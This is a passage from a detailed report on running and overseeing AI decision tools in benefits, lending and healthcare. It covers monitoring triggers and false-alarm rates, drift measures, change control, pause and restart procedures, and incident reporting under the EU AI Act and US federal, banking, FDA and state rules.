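| Transparency | The public transparency entry is missing or out of date (R2 and above) |
| Fairness | The subgroup gap widens over two cycles |
| Accountability | The SRO changes without a handover within ten working days |
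| Redress | Staff miss more than 5% of redress deadlines |
| Technical robustness | A drift alert lasts more than one cycle without action |
| Security | A severity 1 incident occurs, or a known vulnerability affects software the model relies on |
| People and environment | A safeguarding incident occurs, or the service exceeds its sustainability budget |

Some of these work well because they leave no room for dispute, such as whether the new SRO had a handover. They also cover failures that accuracy figures would not reveal.

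The fairness trigger is much weaker. If the true gap between two groups never changes and the measured gap varies at random from one check to the next, any three consecutive measurements have a one in six chance of being in rising order. The first such run comes after about eight measurements on average. The agency would then have to pause a tool that hadn't changed, even if the gap was tiny. The trigger should also require the gap to exceed a stated size.

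The security trigger sets no minimum severity, so a trivial flaw in a software library would stop the service. The robustness trigger has the opposite fault, because a team can avoid a pause by taking any action, such as opening a ticket. CDDO also doesn't define the length of a cycle, and a monthly cycle would give very different protection from a quarterly one.

The accuracy floor needs adapting for live use, because an unaltered scoring tool will get the same result on the same held-out set every week, even if the applicant population has changed. To detect a change in live performance, the agency has to draw new applications at random and have officers decide them independently.

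### False alarms

Suppose officers check 200 applications a week. The tool appears to fall below the 92% floor if it gets 183 or fewer right. With a true accuracy of 94%, that happens by chance in 9.46% of weeks. If the agency paused the tool every time, it would pause a good tool about five times a year. If it checked 200 cases a week from each of ten offices and tracked the offices separately, at least one would appear to breach the floor in 63% of weeks.

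The agency could wait for two breaches in a row, or it could use a control chart, which raises an alarm only when a result is further from the normal level than chance would usually explain. The usual limit is three standard errors, which here means an alarm at 177 or fewer correct answers. The next table compares these rules and a combined rule that raises an alarm when either condition is met.

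| Rule for pausing | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if accuracy falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Any week below 92% | 11 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Two weeks in a row below 92% | 122 weeks | 2.9 weeks |
| 177 or fewer right in one week | 452 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Either of the last two | 100 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

At 90% accuracy the tool sends 80 more applications a week to the wrong officers than at 94%. Waiting for two breaches therefore leads to about 130 more mistakes each time accuracy really falls, but it avoids four or five needless pauses a year. If staff need five minutes to sort an application by hand, each week-long pause takes 167 hours of work.

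The combined rule is the best of the four for this tool. It produces slightly more false alarms than the rule of two breaches but reacts faster, and its speed advantage grows with the size of the fault. If accuracy collapsed to 80%, the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm at the first check, while the rule of two breaches would always take a second week. The agency can use a single week below 92% as its amber signal, which triggers an investigation while the tool keeps running.

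Larger samples also reduce false alarms. With 800 applications a week, a 94% accurate tool would appear to fall below the floor in only about 0.9% of weeks, but officers would have to check four times as many cases.

None of these rules suits rare but serious errors. If the tool sends a terminally ill person's application to the wrong queue, the agency shouldn't wait for the weekly percentage to change. After one confirmed case, it should send all applications from terminally ill people to staff until the team knows the cause.

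### Drift measures

Checking answers takes time, and sometimes the right answer doesn't exist yet. Banks have this problem with every loan, and du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, examine the measures banks use in the meantime. These compare the people now applying with the people on whom the bank built its model. The most widely used is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides people into groups, for instance by income or by score, and calculates:

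PSI = sum over all groups of (share now − share at development) × ln(share now ÷ share at development)

The PSI is zero if no share has changed. By a convention that du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial change.

These limits are the same for any number of people or groups, although both numbers affect how large the index gets by chance. If an agency sorts claims into ten equal bands and nothing has changed, the PSI will exceed 0.1 in roughly a third of checks of 100 claims, but will seldom exceed 0.002 in checks of 10,000. The index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not in the other, which could happen when an agency opens a new way to apply.

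A low PSI can also occur alongside a serious problem. If the share of claims that the agency's first tool flags for checking rises from 13.5% to 19%, the queue grows from 1,350 claims a month to 1,900, far more than the officers can handle. Yet with two groups, flagged and unflagged, the PSI is only 0.022. The flag rate would have to reach about 26% before the PSI rose to 0.1.

An ordinary significance test has the reverse problem, because it can flag a change that hardly anyone would call important. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%.

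They discuss several alternatives to the PSI. One compares the largest relative change in any group with a limit that the organisation chooses according to what it could lose. For the benefits tool, that change is 41%. Another averages effect sizes, which express each change in a form that doesn't depend on sample size. The benefits tool scores 0.16, above the recommended limit of 0.1, so this measure would raise an alarm where the PSI would not. But that limit comes from simulated examples, so it is also a rule of thumb. The agency has a better basis for its own limit. Its officers can check about one claim in seven, so the queue will grow if the tool flags more than 14.3% of claims.

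Even a well-chosen drift measure can't show why something changed. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a score that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender looks up everyone's file for marketing, every customer looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. Drift measures can also miss a real deterioration, such as when prices rise so fast that people with the same recorded incomes can no longer afford their loans. A drift alert is therefore a reason to investigate, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that the tool still works.

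### Late and missing outcomes

Default on a loan usually means three missed payments within 12 months. The lender's tool approves about 700 applications a day, so the lender will have approved about 175,000 more by the time the first day's loans have a full year of results.

The results may still be ambiguous if the group is small. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a business that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% and expects five to default. By chance, ten or more will default in about 3% of such groups. But if the true risk had doubled to 10%, fewer than ten would still default in about 45% of groups. The lender needs to pool several weeks of loans before drawing a conclusion.

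A lender can get an earlier warning of defaults by counting first missed payments after three months and comparing them with the same figure for older loans. Many people who miss one payment catch up, so the lender has to learn from its own records how well early missed payments predict default.

Errors are harder to detect among people who were refused a loan, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Suppose the tool starts declining another 50 reliable applicants a day. The default rate among approved loans doesn't rise and may even fall, so the lender's monitoring shows no problem. If most of those 50 people belong to one group, the lender won't see that in its default figures either.

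The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applications that the tool would decline. If the lender approved one in a hundred, it would make three such loans a day, or about 750 a year. If 20% defaulted, it would know the default rate among declined applicants to within about three percentage points. The lender would lose money on those 150 defaults, and the borrowers' credit records would be damaged. A sensible lender would sample only applications just short of the cut-off and keep the loans small. Where a random approval could injure someone, an organisation has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a second expert's opinion on refused cases. Successful appeals are also informative, but people who appeal are seldom typical of those refused.

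In hospitals, a useful tool can appear less accurate than it is because staff act on its alerts. If a doctor gives antibiotics because of an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may count as false. The hospital should therefore record what staff did after each alert and be suspicious of any accuracy figure that doesn't account for treatment.

### Changes to the tool

An organisation can also pause or retest a tool because it knows that someone has changed it. CDDO distinguishes five kinds of change and varies the response by risk tier:

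| Change | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or configuration | Peer review and log | Peer review and regression tests | Change board and canary release | The same, plus change freezes and a rollback rehearsal |
| Retraining | Comparison with baseline | Repeat of the evaluation | Full revalidation and expert review | Independent revalidation and provision for external audit |
| New version of the department's own model | Version number and change log | Repeat of the evaluation and check of service targets | Canary release to 5%, 25%, then 100% | "Quarterly re-certification supersedes" |
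| Supplier's change of model | Notice to the owner | Regression and bias tests | Pause, revalidation and new transparency entry | Halt until revalidation and SRO sign-off |
| New reference documents for a language model | Spot check | Comparison of unsupported claims with baseline | Expert panel and factual tests | Expert and independent evaluation, with citation audit |

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. A canary release applies the change to a small share of cases first. Lowering the benefits tool's cut-off would presumably count as a configuration change, so at R3 the agency couldn't do it without a hearing before the change board. Without that requirement, such a change would be one of the easiest ways to avoid a launch review.

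CDDO forbids silent updates in every tier and requires a record of each change. When the supplier makes the change, CDDO sets a "presumption to pause" until the department has revalidated the service. The text applies this presumption to all tiers, but the table requires only a notice at R1 and tests at R2. CDDO also doesn't explain who may overrule the presumption, or on what evidence. The R4 entry for a new version is a more serious problem, because a reader could take it to mean that a new version of a critical tool can wait up to three months for its next scheduled check.

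Pausing the tool after a supplier changes the model is sound in principle, because the agency tested a model that is no longer running, but it could be unworkable if the supplier does this every month. If revalidation took three weeks, the tool would be off about 70% of the time. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one silently.

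A supplier may also change a model without telling anyone. To detect this, the agency could run the same 150 applications through the tool every night. If the tool normally gives identical answers to identical inputs and an update alters 2% of them, the agency has a 95% chance of detecting the update on the first night. A language model's answers can vary without any update, so the team would first need to measure the normal variation.

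### Graded states and the OADA score

Most faults call for something between normal running and a complete stop. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (OADA), proposes five states for a tool: deployable, restricted, in need of reassessment, under escalated governance or blocked. Each state has a response, ranging from ordinary monitoring through limits on use to suspension. The OADA framework also has four escalation levels. For example, a minor problem in one group leads to closer monitoring, while a failed repair leads to tighter limits.

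The idea is useful because a team that can restrict a tool will probably act sooner than one that can only shut it down. But someone on call couldn't apply OADA as written. Its triggers are phrases such as "severe threshold instability", without numbers. Its tables list five states and four escalation levels, while the text gives six states and five levels under partly different names.

OADA also combines four measures into a deployment assurance score:

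score = a × (1 − disagreement) + b × (1 − gap in false-flag rates) + c × (1 − gap in miss rates) + d × (1 − instability)

Disagreement is how much different fairness measures conflict, and instability is how fast that disagreement changes as the cut-off moves. The weights a, b, c and d add up to one. Alsayed assigned them by judgement and left tests of other weights to later work.

Alsayed applied the score to a facial recognition model and to two attempts to fix it. One balanced the groups in each batch of training data. The other used focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to difficult cases.

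| | Original | Balanced batches | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% |
| Average false-flag rate | 10.8% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Average miss rate | 42.9% | 40.1% | 50.8% |
| Gap in false-flag rates | 30.4 points | 20.6 points | 30.4 points |
| Gap in miss rates | 69.4 points | 42.4 points | 70.1 points |
| Score | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| State | Escalated governance | Restricted | Reassessment required |

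Focal loss left the gap in false-flag rates unchanged and made every other error measure worse. Yet the score rose from 0.48 to 0.52 and the model moved to a milder state, because disagreement among the fairness measures fell slightly. Alsayed calls this a weak recovery, but a team whose runbook followed the score would relax its controls on a model that had deteriorated.

The published scores don't follow from the formula either. Equal weights would give 0.48, 0.67 and 0.50, and no single set of weights produces both 0.48 and 0.71.

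The formula has no term for overall accuracy, so a tool that is equally wrong about everyone can score well. A tool that never flagged anyone would miss every case in every group and raise no false flags. It would get a perfect score of 1, because there would be no gaps between groups and no disagreement about them. Alsayed's results are consistent with this, since the model's state improves from blocked to deployable as the cut-off rises from 0.20 to 0.90.

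An agency could keep the graded states but drop the score, and set the state by the worst single measure. For the second tool, one week below 92% might lead to a larger sample, and a breach of the combined alarm rule might lead to a pause. If only one group is affected, the agency could send that group's applications to staff and keep using the tool for the rest.

### Stopping and restarting

CDDO requires a named person who can pause, disable or roll back any AI component in live use. The service or product owner is accountable for monitoring and incidents, on-call engineers do the work, and the safety lead is consulted. This leaves the decision to pause mainly with the person whose service would stop. It would be safer to let anyone on call pause the tool without asking, and to require the SRO's signature to restart it. A mistaken pause wastes some staff time, but the owner can make the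 case for a restart the next morning.

The agency can realistically pause a tool only if it has something to use instead. For the tool that picks claims, it can return to the plain rule based on changes of income, which is almost as good, so it has little reason to hesitate. The second tool is harder to replace, because sorting 2,000 applications by hand takes four or five full-time staff. If the agency has moved those people to other work, its managers will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the alarm.

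CDDO sets no general test for restarting after a pause. At a minimum, the team should find the cause, fix it and pass the original gate again on cases that it didn't use for the fix. For the second tool, that again means roughly 1,340 cases, which would take almost seven weeks to collect at the normal rate of 200 a week. But during a pause, staff decide all 2,000 applications a week themselves, so the agency can run the tool silently alongside them and have enough cases within a week. A second officer should review the applications where the tool and staff disagree, since staff will sometimes be wrong.

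The team also has to deal with decisions the faulty tool has already made. With an average delay of 2.2 weeks, the tool will have routed about 4,400 applications at 90% accuracy, sending about 440 to the wrong officers. Staff can find these applicants only if the agency has logged which version of the tool handled each application, and when.

A pause should have a time limit as well. If the tool hasn't passed its gate within, say, 90 days, the agency should withdraw it and treat any successor as a new tool. Otherwise the agency may keep paying for an unused tool that it hasn't formally rejected.

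### Reporting deadlines

The most serious incidents also have reporting deadlines. The British model sets a deadline for reporting internally, while European and American law requires reports to outside authorities.

| Rules | Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operating model | Severity 1 incident | Department to its senior information risk owner, data protection officer and the AI Governance Board | 24 hours |
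| EU AI Act | Serious incident in general | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Death | The same | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | 2 days |
| US device rules | Death, serious injury or certain malfunctions | Manufacturer to the FDA | 30 days |
| US device rules | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | Manufacturer to the FDA | 5 working days |
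| US device rules | Death or serious injury at a hospital | Hospital to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA after a death | 10 working days |

CDDO doesn't define severity 1. Its notice goes only to people in government, so a claimant whose payment the tool delayed would not learn of the incident from it.

The European limits are the latest permitted reporting dates. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

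The definition of "serious incident", which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as well as physical harm. A benefits tool that unlawfully discriminated against one group could therefore start the 15-day reporting period even if it injured nobody.

The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even though the provider normally files the report. If an agency took nine days to tell its supplier about a death, the supplier would have one day left. Deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). An agency should therefore log the time of each alert and list its supplier's emergency contact in the runbook.

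The provider must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model before telling them could break this rule. A runbook should have the team switch the tool off, save a copy of the model and its logs, and only then begin repairs. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

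It isn't clear how much of this applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed many of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply.

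For AI systems that are themselves medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, because European device law has its own reporting system for injuries and deaths. The American deadlines in the table come from Part 803 of the FDA's regulations. Under Part 803, a manufacturer must report even a harmless malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

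Such rules work best when a device fails visibly. IDx-DR, the eye-disease device, missed about 13% of cases in its trial, so a single missed case doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, each extra miss would look like the ones the FDA had already accepted. A clinic would detect the drop only by testing a sample of the patients the device cleared.

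## How the parts map onto legal requirements

Several laws and official policies already require parts of a runbook. The table compares the European Union's AI Act with four American sets of requirements: the White House's rules for federal agencies, the guidance for banks, the FDA's rules for medical devices and New York City's law on hiring tools. Most of the AI Act duties listed don't apply until December 2027 or later.

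| Part of the runbook | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | US banks | FDA, medical devices | New York City, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | High-risk or not, mainly from a list of uses | High-impact or not | Bank rates each model | Device class | One class only |
| Tests before use | Compulsory | Compulsory, except in some pilots | Advised | Depends on the device | Bias audit within the past year |
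| Pass marks | Provider sets them in advance | Not specified | Bank sets them | FDA and manufacturer settle them for each device | None |
| Human oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory | No rule on single cases | Depends on the intended use | None |
| Sign-off | Provider's own declaration for most stand-alone tools | Signed risk acceptance after an in-house review | Bank's own policy | FDA, for most riskier devices | Independent auditor, but nobody approves the tool |
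| Monitoring | Provider's plan and deployer's checks | Compulsory | Advised | Complaint records, and more if the FDA orders it | New audit each year |
| Incident response | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Stop using a non-compliant tool | Adjust or rebuild the model | Report, correct or recall | None |

### Which tools the AI Act covers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act with this year's changes marked. A tool is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Many medical devices fall into this group. A stand-alone tool is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits.

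A provider can argue that a listed tool isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. This exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates things about them. The benefits tool that scores claims very probably profiles people. The second benefits tool only chooses which officers read an application, so its supplier would have a better case for the exemption.

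The supplier makes that decision itself, much as a British product owner picks a risk tier. But it must write down its reasons before launch, register the tool in an EU database and show its reasons to an authority on request.

### Tests, accuracy and oversight

Article 9 is the part of the Act closest to a pass-fail gate. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the tool before putting it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the tool's purpose.

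The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds". The phrase could mean a pass mark with a stated level of confidence, such as sensitivity of at least 85% with 95% confidence, or the cut-off at which the tool flags a case. A careful provider would record both. "Prior defined" is loose too, because testing can take place throughout development. A provider could set a pass mark just below its development results and still have defined it before the final test.

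Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must declare that level in the instructions for use and state how it was measured. This gives deployers a figure to check in a silent trial. If the instructions for the benefits tool declare a sensitivity of 80% and the agency's own trial suggests a value between 71% and 90%, the claim is plausible. A result like Michigan's for the Epic sepsis model, well below the advertised range, would give a European hospital a documented reason to challenge the supplier.

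Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties concern what overseers are able to do and set no standard for how many errors they catch. A provider might meet them with clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning did not make professionals less likely to follow a discriminatory model. A deployer that wants evidence that oversight works still has to test its reviewers, for instance with planted cases.

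The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Most of the Act's other numbers for high-risk tools concern time, such as how long to keep documents, and none sets a minimum level of accuracy.

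### Procedures for providers and deployers

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures, and a good runbook would supply much of it. The procedures must cover tests before, during and after development, and how often staff must run them. They must also cover changes to the tool, monitoring, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A bank that builds its own credit tool can rely on its existing governance rules for most of these requirements, but not for risk management, monitoring or incident reporting.

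Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a tool on the market immediately if they have reason to think it breaks the Act. Article 72 requires them to have a plan for collecting data on the tool's performance throughout its life. The Commission was due to adopt a compulsory template for this plan by February 2026. Under the amended Act, it will instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin for stand-alone tools. Providers that want to be ready for those duties will have to design their monitoring before they see the template.

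Under Article 26, deployers must themselves suspend a tool, and tell the provider and the authority, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. In EU product law, that means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The article sets no numerical threshold, so the deployer's runbook has to specify triggers that staff can apply. For the second benefits tool, these might be the combined alarm rule and any confirmed case of a terminally ill person in the wrong queue, either of which would be enough to suspend the tool.

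Deployers must also keep the tool's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a lender. If it defines default as three missed payments within a year, it would delete the record of a decision before learning whether the decision was right.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of tools for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the tool, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer must send the results to the authority. The 2026 amendments let the deployer refer to its data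 protection assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of writing the same material again.

An agency that changes a purchased tool may take on the provider's duties as well. Article 25 treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk tool as its provider. If the benefits agency retrained a supplier's model on its own claims data, and the supplier's original assessment had not planned for this, the agency could become responsible for the tests, the documentation and the declaration that the tool complies.

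### Who checks the provider

Before launch, every high-risk tool must go through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, credit and benefits. It checks its own procedures and documents, signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the tool, without having to show the test results to an outsider first.

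Biometric tools are an exception, because their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied an official technical standard or, where available, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. Medical devices go through the assessment in device law, which now also has to cover the AI Act's requirements.

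A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a tool that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers therefore have good reason to decide in advance what may change and by how much.

Market surveillance authorities can still check a self-assessed tool by demanding its documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess the tool and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. However, an authority will usually use these powers after the tool has started making decisions.

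### The new dates

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone tools and 2 August 2027 for those in products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The firm says the delay gives businesses time to understand the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures, "many of which are still being developed".

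The missing standards matter because a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and an authority may disagree. If the standards bodies don't produce the standards, the Commission can write common specifications. A provider may depart from these if it justifies its own solution as at least equivalent.

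Different rules apply to tools already in use. If a lender launches a credit tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly on or after 2 December. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if monitoring suggests the model needs rebuilding. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, so launching early would only delay the duties for the benefits agency.

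### American federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the rules for American federal agencies. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. A tool can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. If the benefits agency were an American federal agency, the rules would apply even though officers check every flagged claim, because the score alone determines whose payment is held.

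Agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. test the tool before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor performance and harmful effects
4. train the people who use the tool
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback

The impact assessment includes many of the elements of a gate. It must compare the tool's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, which for the benefits agency would include its simple rule based on changes in income. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign. The person who signs may overrule the reviewer, but the objection stays on file.

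Agencies must test a tool even if the supplier won't let them see the model or its data. In that case, they must either query the service and examine its outputs, or give the supplier test cases and obtain the results. The first method gives better evidence, since a supplier that holds the test cases can tune its model to them.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply. One of the two exceptions covers pilots. A pilot qualifies if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The agency must also let people who may interact with the AI choose whether to take part, when possible.

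The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency should write an end date and a maximum number of cases into its pilot certificate. Otherwise a pilot could run for years without the full safeguards. Giving people the choice to take part also works poorly when they don't deal with the tool directly. Officers use the benefits tool, and a claimant whose payment it delays may never know it exists.

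The second way around a practice is a waiver, which the Chief AI Officer can grant for one application after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. These are better controls than CDDO sets for accepting a failed result. However, the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to want the tool launched.

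M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to set a pass mark before testing. They must have a plan to stop using a tool that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but they decide what that level is and could do so after seeing the results.

### American banks

In April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC) issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2. It replaced the 2011 guidance on which many runbooks are based, but keeps the basic design of validation (generally before first use), comparison of outputs with real outcomes, monitoring, and "effective challenge".

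The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Three other features limit its use as a runbook for lending decisions. First, it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It covers a bank's scoring model but not a language model that reads the applicant's documents, even if both contribute to the same refusal. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of such systems. Until the supervisors issue more specific guidance, each bank has to decide on suitable controls.

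Second, the guidance is written for the safety of banks and defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a bank's tool wrongly refuses 50 reliable applicants a day, the bank loses some interest income, but the applicants bear most of the harm. A validation team could follow the guidance carefully and never measure that harm. Other laws protect applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, entitles people refused credit to the specific reasons.

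Third, the bank sets its own performance thresholds. When results fall persistently outside them, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. An urgent business need can justify using a model before validation, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Under the guidance, the rigour of a review also matters more than where the validation team sits in the organisation. This is sensible for a small bank that can't afford a separate department, but a large bank can then more easily keep validators close to the people whose work they judge.

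### Medical devices and hospital software

The FDA's system is the clearest exception to organizations setting their own pass marks. Before selling a riskier device, a manufacturer usually has to convince the agency that its evidence is good enough, as the maker of IDx-DR did with goals for sensitivity and specificity.

The FDA extends this approach to updates through predetermined change control plans, and it issued final guidance on them in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The method for developing and testing changes includes acceptance criteria that the update must meet. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a change that follows it without a new application.

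Suppose the maker of an eye-disease device wants to support a new camera. Its plan could require sensitivity of at least 85% and specificity of at least 82.5% on a fresh set of images from that camera. Under the plan, the maker can release an update that reaches 88% and 84%, but not one with 83% sensitivity. The European rule on planned changes is similar, but for most stand-alone tools in Europe the provider would both write and approve the plan.

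Much hospital software doesn't go through FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions and relaxed its approach to some software that offers only a single recommendation.

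Another set of rules covered some of the remaining tools. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified electronic health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers, such as a sepsis alert (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks, how developers validated it and how well it performs. The certification rules never set a minimum performance level, but a hospital could use the disclosures to check whether the supplier had tested the tool on patients like its own.

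These disclosures, often called model cards, are about to become voluntary. ONC, the health department office that runs the certification programme, finalised the HTI-5 rule in October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and ends the model card requirement, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The proposed version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 criteria. Most of the final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

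According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change. The staff who choose and test a tool need the information in the cards more than bedside doctors do, though ONC's complaint is fair if clinicians never opened them. Yesil (2026) argues in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that hospitals will now have to build their own vetting, and notes that Epic has promised to keep disclosing while smaller developers don't have to.

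Hospitals should have been doing local tests anyway, as the record of Epic's sepsis model shows. The change makes those tests harder to plan. For example, a hospital that doesn't know whether a model was trained on children's records won't know to test it separately on children. The simplest response is to require the disclosures in the purchase contract, though a small clinic will have less bargaining power than a large hospital chain. For a tool that is neither an FDA-regulated device nor subject to a disclosure rule, the hospital's runbook may be the only formal check before the tool affects patients.

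### States, cities and the NIST framework

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

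The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, using the same calculation as the four-fifths rule. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied and can keep using the tool, though the employer may still face a discrimination claim.

The city's rules also cover a tool only if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. If a manager gives the score the same weight as an interview, the employer can argue that the tool needs no audit.

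California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. By 1 January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain its role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Some of the opt-out exceptions for hiring and work decisions apply only if the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The regulations don't specify how well it must work.

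California's definition of human involvement is more useful than most. It requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who clicks to reject candidates because of a low score would not meet this definition, so the employer would have to treat its tool as automated. Like the rest of the privacy regulations, the definition applies to businesses and not to a state benefits agency.

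The second set of Californian rules, from the state's Civil Rights Council, has applied to employers since October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. If someone sues for discrimination, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the results. A well-kept runbook would therefore give an employer evidence for its defence, but it would be evidence against an employer that found a problem and ignored it.

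Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. The original text required developers and deployers of high-risk tools to take reasonable care against discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, complete annual impact assessments and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, to leave time for changes in its next session. The 2024 text shows how a state might design such a law, but it may not describe current duties in Colorado.

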